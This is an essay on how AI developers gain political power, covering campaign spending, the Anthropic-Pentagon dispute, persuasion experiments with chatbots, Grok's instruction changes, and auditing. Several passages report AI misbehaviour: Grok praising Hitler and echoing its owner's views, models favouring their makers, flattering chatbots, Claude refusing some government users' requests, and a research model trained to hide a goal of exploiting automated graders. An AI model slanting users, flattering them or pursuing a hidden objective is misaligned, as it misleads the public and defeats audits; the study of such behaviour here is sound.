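Companies can also help shape a bill into a law they can accept. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025, its sponsor, Scott Wiener, introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it. Wiener has since won a seat in Congress with Public First's help.

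Something similar happened to New York's RAISE Act. The legislature passed it with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December 2025, and the maximum fell to $3 million. The campaign against Bores six months later attracted far more attention, but his defeat didn't change the law. Culpepper's theory of quiet politics predicts that companies will do best in negotiations that attract little public attention.

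OpenAI and Anthropic both backed further California bills in September 2026, while the network that OpenAI's president had helped to fund was still campaigning for Congress to override state rules. A company may support a law because it is sensible or because it fears a stricter one. As with Amodei's own proposals, the best clue to its motive is how much the law would burden the company, and a duty to publish a document it already publishes adds very little burden.

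### AI money on both sides

James Madison hoped that competing interests would check one another, and in one respect they did. Politicians whom Leading the Future attacks can now expect help, so they have less reason to fear an attack. Public First also spent money defending a position that most voters seem to share, against donors who might otherwise have had no well-funded opponent.

The two networks check each other only on questions where they disagree. Both promote AI, as Bloomberg reported, and neither campaigns for a halt to frontier development, public ownership of AI or a large tax on developers. Candidates who favour such policies have no comparable source of money. If Anthropic changed its mind, most of the money for regulation might disappear.

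But the debate doesn't depend entirely on AI money. Dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against technology companies, and residents voted to restrict data centres without help from a developer. Guardrails Alliance, a newer super PAC critical of the industry, spent more than $2 million against two candidates, and both lost.

Some individual donors also spent far more than the AI networks. Elon Musk, who controls the developer xAI, spent more than $445 million on the elections. Neither network's total includes this money because he was supporting Republicans in general. About $224 million of it went to Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. Sherrod Brown, whom Fairshake had spent $40 million to defeat, won back a Senate seat in Ohio the same night.

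AI companies could spend far more in the future. At the price on the first day of trading, the shares held by Anthropic's seven founders were worth about $130 billion, more than a thousand times the two networks' combined spending.

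## Can governments hold AI developers in check?

Winning elections matters less to AI developers if whoever takes office can force them to obey. The United States nearly tested this power in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes and the Pentagon retaliated. Two federal courts disagreed about whether the retaliation was lawful.

### What each side can use

A government can restrain AI developers by passing laws, choosing what it buys, restricting chip exports and, as a last resort, using force, but these tools differ a lot in strength. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025 was worth up to $200 million over two years. That averages at most $100 million a year, less than 0.3% of the company's current revenue, so losing the contract alone would hardly hurt it. Export rules can cripple a foreign developer but have little effect on one whose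 data centres are at home. Soldiers could occupy a data centre and copy a model's files, but the government would still need people who know how to build the next model.

Developers understand their models better than officials do, much as AT&T understood its costs better than its regulators did. Developers can also refuse to sell to a government, or train a model to refuse certain tasks. Refusal hurts most when a government depends on the service and has no substitute. An agency that has built its software around one model may need months to change, even if an equally good one is on sale. If a single developer had by far the best system, its refusal could amount to a veto, and the government would have strong reasons to take over the company or ally with it.

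### The dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks its targets without a person deciding. The Pentagon worked under those terms and gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after an 18-month review.

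In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. For instance, agencies can already buy Americans' location data from brokers without a warrant, and an AI system could turn that data into a record of where almost everyone goes.

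On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats seem to contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is too important to do without.

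Amodei refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some of them six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. This last order was by far the most dangerous, because Anthropic needs computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all have military contracts. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed this order.

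Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning his under secretary, Emil Michael, sent Amodei a draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here", though he had just described Anthropic as a hostile party in an official memo. The two sides never reached a deal.

Hegseth had invoked two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The courts' first rulings conflicted, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* recounts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on 26 March. On 8 April, three judges of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation they were reviewing. They thought it would be worse for judges to manage how the military obtains AI during a war than for one company to face a "relatively contained risk of financial harm".

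The final rulings conflicted too. On 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, had denied it a fair chance to respond first, and had no basis for believing it would sabotage anything. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation two to one. Other federal agencies may use Claude again, but the ban on using it in Pentagon contract work stands. By mid-October, though, the Pentagon hadn't posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

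On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged them to refuse, according to Foretek (2026) in Law360. News reports up to 3 December mentioned no decision. Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026) thinks this one will probably succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

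### How two statutes gave opposite results

| | California judgment | D.C. Circuit ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
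| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Did officials punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |

The Washington case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority took it to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, whatever the motive, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade association that supported Anthropic in court. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The majority accepted that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive under the statute in her case, but held that the statute in theirs didn't require one.

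Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, relying on the principle that a general word at the end of a list takes its meaning from the words before it. A park's ban on "cars, motorcycles and other vehicles", for example, probably doesn't cover pushchairs. Similarly, "otherwise manipulate" comes after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so Henderson thought it covered only hostile or deceptive acts. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that, under the majority's reading, any software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could count as a security risk.

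The courts also disagreed about free speech, and the statutes' wording can't explain that disagreement, since both courts were judging the same events. Lin relied on what officials had said. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael's memo listed its hostility in the press among the reasons for the designation. The D.C. Circuit replied that the Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy and acted only when the company rejected a contract term. That explains the timing well, but not why the Pentagon responded so severely, because Amodei had offered to help it move to another supplier, and a department that only wanted different terms could have accepted.

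The courts also gave different weight to what Anthropic could do to a model in military use. Lin found it undisputed that the company can't see, change or switch off Claude once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) stressed training instead, and noted that Claude had refused government users' requests more than once. One case involved the ordinary commercial version at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. A refused public health question is poor evidence that a system would fail in combat, but no test can cover every situation in a war, so the worry about unexpected refusals has some basis.

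### A check on the state or a supplier's veto?

The government's best argument appears in the only outside brief filed on its side in Washington, by the America First Policy Institute (AFPI). AFPI argued that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter vital technology creates a danger whatever its intentions. Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president who fights a war badly. People who like Anthropic's two limits might object if a developer whose owner despised the next president had a model that declined to help enforce tax or competition law.

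Anthropic's supporters can accept most of this. Lin herself wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier. Supporters object to the punishment, which could frighten companies that had no part in the dispute. Seventeen former security officials from administrations of both parties made this case to the D.C. Circuit in October, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can bring a designation. Some refusals are also worth having, such as when a military AI system refuses an unlawful order.

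By Dahl's test, each side had limited power over the other. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with ruin and still couldn't get it to change its terms. Anthropic couldn't stop the Pentagon from buying unrestricted AI elsewhere, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), but the company later completed its record share sale. The government also still wanted the company's products. In April, while government lawyers were defending the designation, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's new model Mythos, according to news reports that Lin cited.

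The dispute is only weak evidence that governments can protect the public from developers, because the US government used its strongest powers against a company that wanted tighter limits on surveillance and weapons than the government did.

### Promises, fines and orders

Governments can also ask developers for promises, which is the mildest form of control. Four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic, the company joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the arrangement. He called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it has no legal force.

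Earlier voluntary safety commitments give some idea of what to expect. Joe Biden's administration obtained them from sixteen companies in 2023 and 2024. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the companies' public conduct in "Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?" (2025), and on average the companies earned only a little over half the available points. They did worst on protecting their models from theft. The researchers could see only what companies disclosed, so some may have done more than they got credit for.

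The accord could still have some effect. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive the public, so a signatory that lied about its audits would risk legal action. But the president chooses both the commission's leaders and the accord's overseer, so he can press a company he dislikes to honour every promise while ignoring the failures of one he likes.

The European Union relies on law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. It can also demand documents, test models and order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone is about $1 billion, more than 300 times the largest fine New York's RAISE Act allows.

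Four months is too short to show how firmly the Commission will use these powers. The Commission took two years to fine Elon Musk's social network X under another technology law, the Digital Services Act, and a case that began in August 2026 would end in 2028 at that pace. Developers can also keep products out of Europe, as Meta did with some open-weight models in 2024, citing uncertainty about the rules. Europe has few frontier developers of its own to supply replacements.

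European law covers much less of governments' own use of AI. The EU's AI Act exempts military and national security uses, so it wouldn't stop a European defence ministry from demanding the same two uses that Anthropic refused. This weakens the claim in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) that the dispute couldn't have happened this way in Europe.

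China controls its companies more tightly than the United States does. Under rules from 2023, chatbots for the general public must uphold "core socialist values", and their makers must undergo a security assessment. State bodies also take small stakes with special rights. One holds 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which gave it a board seat. When Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in October 2020, the regulators stopped the record share sale of his company Ant Group within days. Ma largely disappeared from public life, and no court intervened. By contrast, the American company Anthropic sued its government twice, won once and was still able to sell its shares.

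Even this control has economic limits. As growth slowed, Beijing eased its campaign against technology companies, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma to a public meeting with other business leaders. The structural power of business that Lindblom described seems to persist in a one-party state, though it protects companies and does little for anybody else. China ranks best on whether a government can restrain developers and worst on whether ordinary people can restrain the government.

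### Nationalisation

A government could also own the leading developers or run them directly. Supporters argue that a public owner would have no shareholders to satisfy, could guard models against foreign spies and could end the race between domestic companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States would have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028.

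A president probably couldn't seize AI developers alone. In 1952, Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had needed authority from Congress. But a president can get much of the same control without a formal seizure, by combining contracts, investments and security rules that companies accept.

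The Manhattan Project shows how few people can know what a secret government programme is doing. Truman was vice president for nearly three months without learning that it was building an atomic bomb, and most of Congress didn't know either. In 1946, Congress put a five-member civilian commission in charge of nuclear technology and created a joint committee of both houses to supervise it. More people then took part in decisions, although the president kept the final say over using the bomb.

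Public ownership therefore doesn't spread power by itself. Its simplest form puts the developers under the head of government, and nonplus traces most of the risk of rule by a few to heads of government. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by copying independent central banks, which are publicly owned but set interest rates without taking orders from the president or prime minister. Such a body depends on officials whom the leader can't easily dismiss, but the US Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to create such jobs in several recent cases.

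### Joint control by several governments

In principle, sharing control among several countries, as Amodei wants, would stop any one leader from holding all of it. The first attempt to do this with a dangerous technology failed. In 1946, the United States proposed an international authority to own or manage the riskiest nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union objected that the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working and that no country could veto punishments for violations.

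Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, did much better. The United States began with about 61% of the votes, but important decisions also needed support from other members, and a later agreement capped any one member's share at 40%. Other countries joined despite American dominance because membership gave them access to satellites they couldn't have launched themselves. Most governments are similarly unable to build frontier AI on their own.

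Whether countries share control depends on the voting rules. Suppose one country has 52% of the votes and four others have 12% each. If a simple majority is enough, the four can never pass or block anything. If decisions need two-thirds, the largest member has to persuade at least two of the others. Yet if all the data centres are on the largest member's territory, its government could ignore the vote and send in troops. Members could spread the data centres among themselves and divide the digital key to the model's files, so that three of the five would have to cooperate to unlock them. Cryptographers have known how to divide a key since 1979, but a model has to be unlocked to run, and whoever holds the machines might copy it then.

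Joint control may also do little for people inside each country. Five heads of government could share a surveillance system as easily as one could run it, and each might choose not to question what the others did at home. Countries outside the group, including most poor ones, would have no vote.

### Preventing an alliance of leader and company

A leader and a developer restrain each other only while the developer can refuse the leader's demands without serious harm to itself. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Henderson's warning that, after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". A company facing that choice has a strong reason to become the leader's ally.

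The ruling also weakens the idea of training AI to refuse unlawful orders, because the majority counted trained refusals as a reason to exclude Claude. A company that writes those refusals will always face the complaint that nobody elected it. Congress could answer the complaint by writing the limits into law. If it banned mass surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data, "all lawful uses" would no longer include that surveillance. Congress could also require a person to approve every lethal strike. The main American rule on human judgment in autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which a defence secretary can rewrite.

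A law won't help much if the president's party controls Congress and doesn't want to enforce it. Other people then need to be able to find out what the government is doing and object. Inspectors who don't report to the president could read the records of how agencies use AI. Congress could require a hearing before the government blacklists a domestic supplier, except in a real emergency. Employees can also object, as staff at OpenAI and Google did when they filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their own companies stood to gain from its exclusion.

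Speed is the hardest problem. Lin first blocked the government's actions four weeks after Trump's order and gave her final judgment after six months, which is very fast for a court but slow compared with a software update. It would help to require a second, independent body to approve any change to the AI that an army or police force uses, because the people trying to make the change would then have to wait.

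## Can developers steer what people believe through their models?

A developer can rewrite a chatbot's instructions in an afternoon without needing approval from anyone outside the company, and the new version may then answer a billion people's questions about wars, taxes and candidates. Lukes's third dimension of power, shaping what people want, is hard to prove. But researchers can now measure part of it by giving some people a chatbot with a known slant and comparing them with people who got a neutral one.

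### Where a developer's choices enter a model

A model first learns from a huge collection of text that the developer selects. Leaving out one newspaper or counting another twice changes which facts and opinions the model tends to repeat. Developers also add material for particular purposes. In June 2025, Elon Musk invited users of his social network X to post "divisive facts", which he described as politically incorrect but factually true, for training Grok, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026).

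Next, people or other AI models compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more common. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer about rent control that stresses the tenants who keep their homes over one that stresses the flats that landlords stop building. Training then pushes the model toward stressing the tenants, even though nobody at the company took a position on rent control. Raters and users also like being agreed with. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which flattering chatbots endorsed users' opinions almost 50% more than other people did, and users trusted those chatbots more.

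Developers also write rules for how a model should behave, such as whether it should give an opinion about abortion, and train it on answers that follow them. Finally, they add standing instructions, usually called a system prompt, which the model reads before every conversation and the user normally doesn't see. Changing these instructions is the quickest way to alter a chatbot's politics because it requires no retraining.

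Each of these steps can produce a slant that nobody intended. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* reports that most larger models lean slightly left on average. Jillian Fisher, who has tested the effects of slanted models, says engineers may not intend to build them, but their many design decisions can skew the result, according to GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some systems play down controversies about their own makers. An executive might have ordered that, or employees might simply have written cautious examples about their employer.

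An unintended slant can mislead people as much as a deliberate one. But someone who slants a model deliberately can choose the subject and the timing. For example, a company could wait until the week before a vote on a bill that would regulate it, then slant its model's answers about that bill.

### What the experiments found

Before the 2024 presidential election, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues asked 2,306 Americans to chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations raised support for the model's candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), a commentary published with the study in *Nature*. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The effect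 reached double digits in Massachusetts, where the model discussed a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Voters probably had weaker opinions about that measure than about Trump.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study published in *Science* the same month, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The average version of the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group.

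The study also shows that a model's persuasiveness depends greatly on the developer's choices. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were about the same size. Hackenburg and colleagues predicted a slightly smaller gain, 3.2 points, from training a model with a hundred times more computing power. The newer version's share of accurate claims was also about 12.5 percentage points lower. Giving the models personal information about the user, which many people fear most, added less than half a point of persuasiveness.

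But smaller developers can make persuasive models too. The researchers had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least twelve possible replies from a small open-weight model at each turn. The small model then persuaded people at least as well as the older GPT-4o.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), a team with several of the same members, compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. Coaching that let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place didn't close the gap.

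The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people were very bad at noticing when a partner had made things up. A developer might therefore be able to steer opinion without lying, by training its model to supply many true facts for one side and few for the other.

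| What the AI tried to change | Participants | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for a US presidential candidate | 2,306 Americans | 2 to 3 points | About a third left after a month |
| Views on 707 political issues | 76,977 British adults | 9.4 points on average | 36% to 42% left after a month, for GPT-4o |
| Views on 10 British policies | 2,782 people who answered again | 12.9 points | 1.9 points left after 5 to 10 months |
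| Gifts to charity from a £1 bonus | 2,888 people | 21 pence more than a neutral chat | None detectable after about 4.5 months |

### Slant that users don't expect

Those models were instructed to persuade. A developer trying to steer its ordinary users would more likely slant the model's answers when they ask for information or advice, and a few experiments test something closer to this.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without telling them it might be slanted. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services, showed the model their plan and then revised it. Democrats with the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans with the liberal model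 cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. Noticing the slant didn't protect people from it, though those who knew more about AI were swayed slightly less.

In the other task, participants learned about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a marriage that is harder to dissolve. Four-fifths began by asking what the subject was, much as they would with a search engine. The slanted models usually moved opinions, but the supposedly neutral model also shifted participants from both parties to the left on the subjects that liberals tend to favour. This illustrates how hard it is to build a neutral model, even for an experiment.

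A chatbot's ordinary answers can influence people even when nobody has instructed it to. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots answered simple questions about historical events, and their summaries shifted readers' social and political opinions. Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026) calls the shifts subtle and notes that they occurred even when the summaries were accurate.

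Other results suggest limits to this influence. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, found that chatbots persuaded people with moderate views more easily, and that people with extreme views sometimes became more entrenched when a chatbot disagreed with them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a two-stage experiment on 1,968 people using GPT-4, reports that AI made people's existing political attitudes weaker but not stronger. If that result holds generally, a developer could more easily make people doubt a cause than make them enthusiastic about one.

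Researchers also disagree about whether conversations with AI are more persuasive than written messages. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive or tailored messages weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the *Science* study, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. The *Science* study had far more participants, but the two studies used different models, messages and countries, so both results could be right.

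### From a survey to an election

All these participants had agreed to take part in a study, and most were paid. In the 2026 experiments a typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes, much longer than most voters would choose to spend debating it with an AI. Hackenburg and his co-authors raise this problem in both papers. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) adds that participants in the election study knew the AI would try to persuade them. That could have made them more resistant than ordinary users, but it also means they had agreed to listen.

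Users also choose what to talk about. A request for a soup recipe gives a chatbot no natural opening to discuss tax, and users would soon complain if it did so anyway. Users who distrust one chatbot can ask another, and voters also hear from relatives, newspapers and competing parties. If two popular chatbots lean in opposite directions, their effects may partly cancel out.

A shift on an opinion scale doesn't necessarily change a vote. A voter whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 23 out of 100 will still vote for the opponent. The effects also fade. In the 2026 study, a 12.9-point effect had shrunk to 1.9 points by the follow-up. But participants had at most a few conversations on each subject, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether frequent use would sustain or increase the effect. A familiar assistant might also persuade people better than an unfamiliar one in a survey.

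Those who worry about steering answer that a very small effect can decide a close election if enough people use the same system. In 2020, about 43,000 votes in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin separated Joe Biden from a tie in the Electoral College. Imagine a similar group of states with 10 million voters and a margin of 40,000. Assume that:

- 30% of the voters use one developer's chatbot;
- a tenth of those users ask it something relevant to the election;
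- its slant makes 2% of the people who ask switch candidates, all in the same direction.

Suppose three million people use the chatbot, 300,000 of them ask about the election, and 2% of those who ask, or 6,000, switch candidates. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 12,000, which is not enough to change the result. If half the users ask instead of a tenth, 30,000 switch, the margin changes by 60,000 and the other candidate wins. The number of people who ask can therefore matter as much as how persuasive the answer is. The 2% is a guess, since none of these experiments observed how people voted after using a slanted chatbot in everyday life.

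A national election is also a poor target, because voters know the candidates and journalists watch closely. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the subject and 5.4 among those who knew more. A developer might achieve more with a slanted explanation of a bill on AI liability than with praise for a presidential candidate. Few voters would ask about the bill, but a local reporter or a legislator's assistant preparing a briefing might. This would be quiet politics of the kind Culpepper described, though researchers have yet to test such persuasion on people in those jobs.

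### What happened with Grok

Most standing instructions are hidden from users, but Grok's made news repeatedly in 2025. In February, users discovered an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation, according to a Verge article cited in *Corporate Loyalty*. An xAI executive said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it. After the "white genocide" answers in May, xAI began to publish Grok's standing instructions.

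In June, Musk publicly complained about one of Grok's answers on political violence and said he was working on it. Early in July, xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler on X. The company deleted posts, took Grok offline and changed its instructions again, according to press reports listed in *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of how users view such instructions. xAI later blamed old code that had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users. The following week, the Pentagon gave xAI and three other developers contracts worth up to $200 million each, so the scandal did little to deter at least one large customer.

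Grok 4, released in the same month, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a contested question. xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model looked up what its company or owner had said when a user asked what Grok thought. *Don't Change My View* (2025) records that instructions published by then told the model to seek a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" when a user tried to force a partisan answer. Such an instruction can't guarantee non-partisan answers.

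The New York Times asked successive versions of Grok the same political questions that summer. By mid-July, updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy, but to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. An owner can evidently change a model's politics, but not very precisely.

If xAI's explanations are true, single employees could change what millions of people read without anyone checking. Otherwise, the owner or his managers ordered at least some of the changes. The public found out mainly because the results were crude. If the chatbot had merely put one side's arguments first and explained them at greater length, it would probably not have made headlines.

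*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. When first asked about abortion, and when first pressed, Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its replies. Grok 4.3 was more willing to answer conservatives, and the content of its answers had also changed considerably. It was the only system in the study that adjusted its answers about guns to a user's stated views on abortion. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended any of this.

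### Rules that developers publish

A developer that publishes its rules gives outsiders a standard to test the model against. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to be even-handed and, by default, to keep its opinions on divisive political questions to itself. It also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. This resembles the argument about Kapp's failed coup, because Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" whose refusal can stop a ruler. Claude is meant to judge whether a bid for power is legitimate by considering whether the person uses fair methods such as winning elections, remains subject to courts and the press, and acts openly.

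The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec deals with power less directly. In it, OpenAI commits not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people on a large scale or erode participation in civic processes. OpenAI also instructs the models not to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users.

These promises are useful because an employee asked to make ChatGPT favour a candidate could point to them, and a journalist could check the model's answers against them.

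But the companies write the rules, interpret them and can replace them. Broad words like "manipulation" also leave room for judgment, since a model that corrects a user's mistake about vaccines is trying to change that person's mind too. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models. The company says it also trains some specialised models that don't fully fit the constitution, and the public can't check whether a model follows its rules if neither has been published.

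### Testing for slant and hidden loyalties

Outsiders can test a public chatbot without the developer's permission. They can ask the same question many times, change the political identity of the imaginary user, or swap the names of two parties and see whether the answer changes. *Don't Change My View* tests for ideological steering, and one of its experiments uses Grok 4 with its original instructions as the neutral baseline. Such comparisons are good at detecting a change, but they will miss any slant already in the baseline.

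Defining a neutral answer is harder. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a large study in which people rated AI answers, measures neutrality by whether opposing sides approve of an answer about equally. This avoids giving one expert the power to define neutrality, but it could reward a model for being vague, or for treating a false claim as respectable because one party believes it. In the election experiments, the models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, so a model that became more accurate might look less balanced.

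Testing a model's answers is much less effective against a hidden loyalty, because a developer would design the loyalty to escape such tests. An auditor can check whether a model treats one person's or company's interests differently from those of similar people or companies. *Corporate Loyalty* shows that mild favouritism is detectable. A thorough audit also covers the training data, the records of who changed what, and the model's internal activity.

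Access to a model's parameters and training data makes it much easier to find a hidden objective. In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and failed. The hidden objective was to exploit flaws in automated graders, and a developer protecting a real secret might hide it better. 80,000 Hours considers such audits, and security against tampering by staff, among the more tractable ways to reduce the danger.

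### Who can check

The people best able to inspect a model work for the company that made it. *Playing with the dials of belief* points out that outsiders can see little of how developers choose a model's settings, how often they change them or what the combined effects are. Developers could fix part of this with little effort by publishing standing instructions with a dated record of every change, and by keeping old versions available for comparison. xAI's published instructions didn't prevent the Hitler posts, but they helped outsiders see within hours what the company had changed. Audits for hidden loyalties require full access, which Mowshowitz says outside evaluators still lack.

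A government could require that access, but it might use it to impose its own slant, as China does. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Few people object to those words, but a president who decides which answers count as neutral also gains influence over what other users read, because developers may not want to maintain a separate version for the government. It would be safer to have several bodies with different funders and political sympathies run the same tests and publish the results, because a developer or president would find it harder to control them all.

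## Will most people keep their bargaining power and a share of the gains?

People who see through a slanted chatbot still need a way to make governments and companies listen. In the past, people have often had one because governments and employers depended on their work. In April 1893, Belgium's parliament refused to give all men the vote. The Belgian Workers' Party called a general strike, and within about a week parliament gave way. The electorate grew from about 137,000 to nearly 1.4 million, although some men got two or three votes each and women got none.

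The strike succeeded because mine owners and ministers needed the strikers. If AI and robots could do most work, an employer could let a strike go on indefinitely. Most people's influence, and their share of what the machines produced, would then depend on what else they had to bargain with.

### Why work gives people political weight

A strike is the most direct way to use work as leverage. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports along the American east and Gulf coasts. After three days they won a 62% pay rise over six years, and the contract that followed also limited automation. Few groups can do this, and a strike by the same number of shop assistants scattered across the country would have gone almost unnoticed.

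Taxes give workers a less visible kind of influence. Payroll and personal income taxes supply more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, although part of the income tax falls on investments. A government that depends on taxing people's earnings has a selfish reason to build schools, treat the sick and keep its courts honest enough for people to start businesses. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly in arguing that this dependence helped people win political rights. Their examples include South Korea and Taiwan, where autocrats had to invest in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later.

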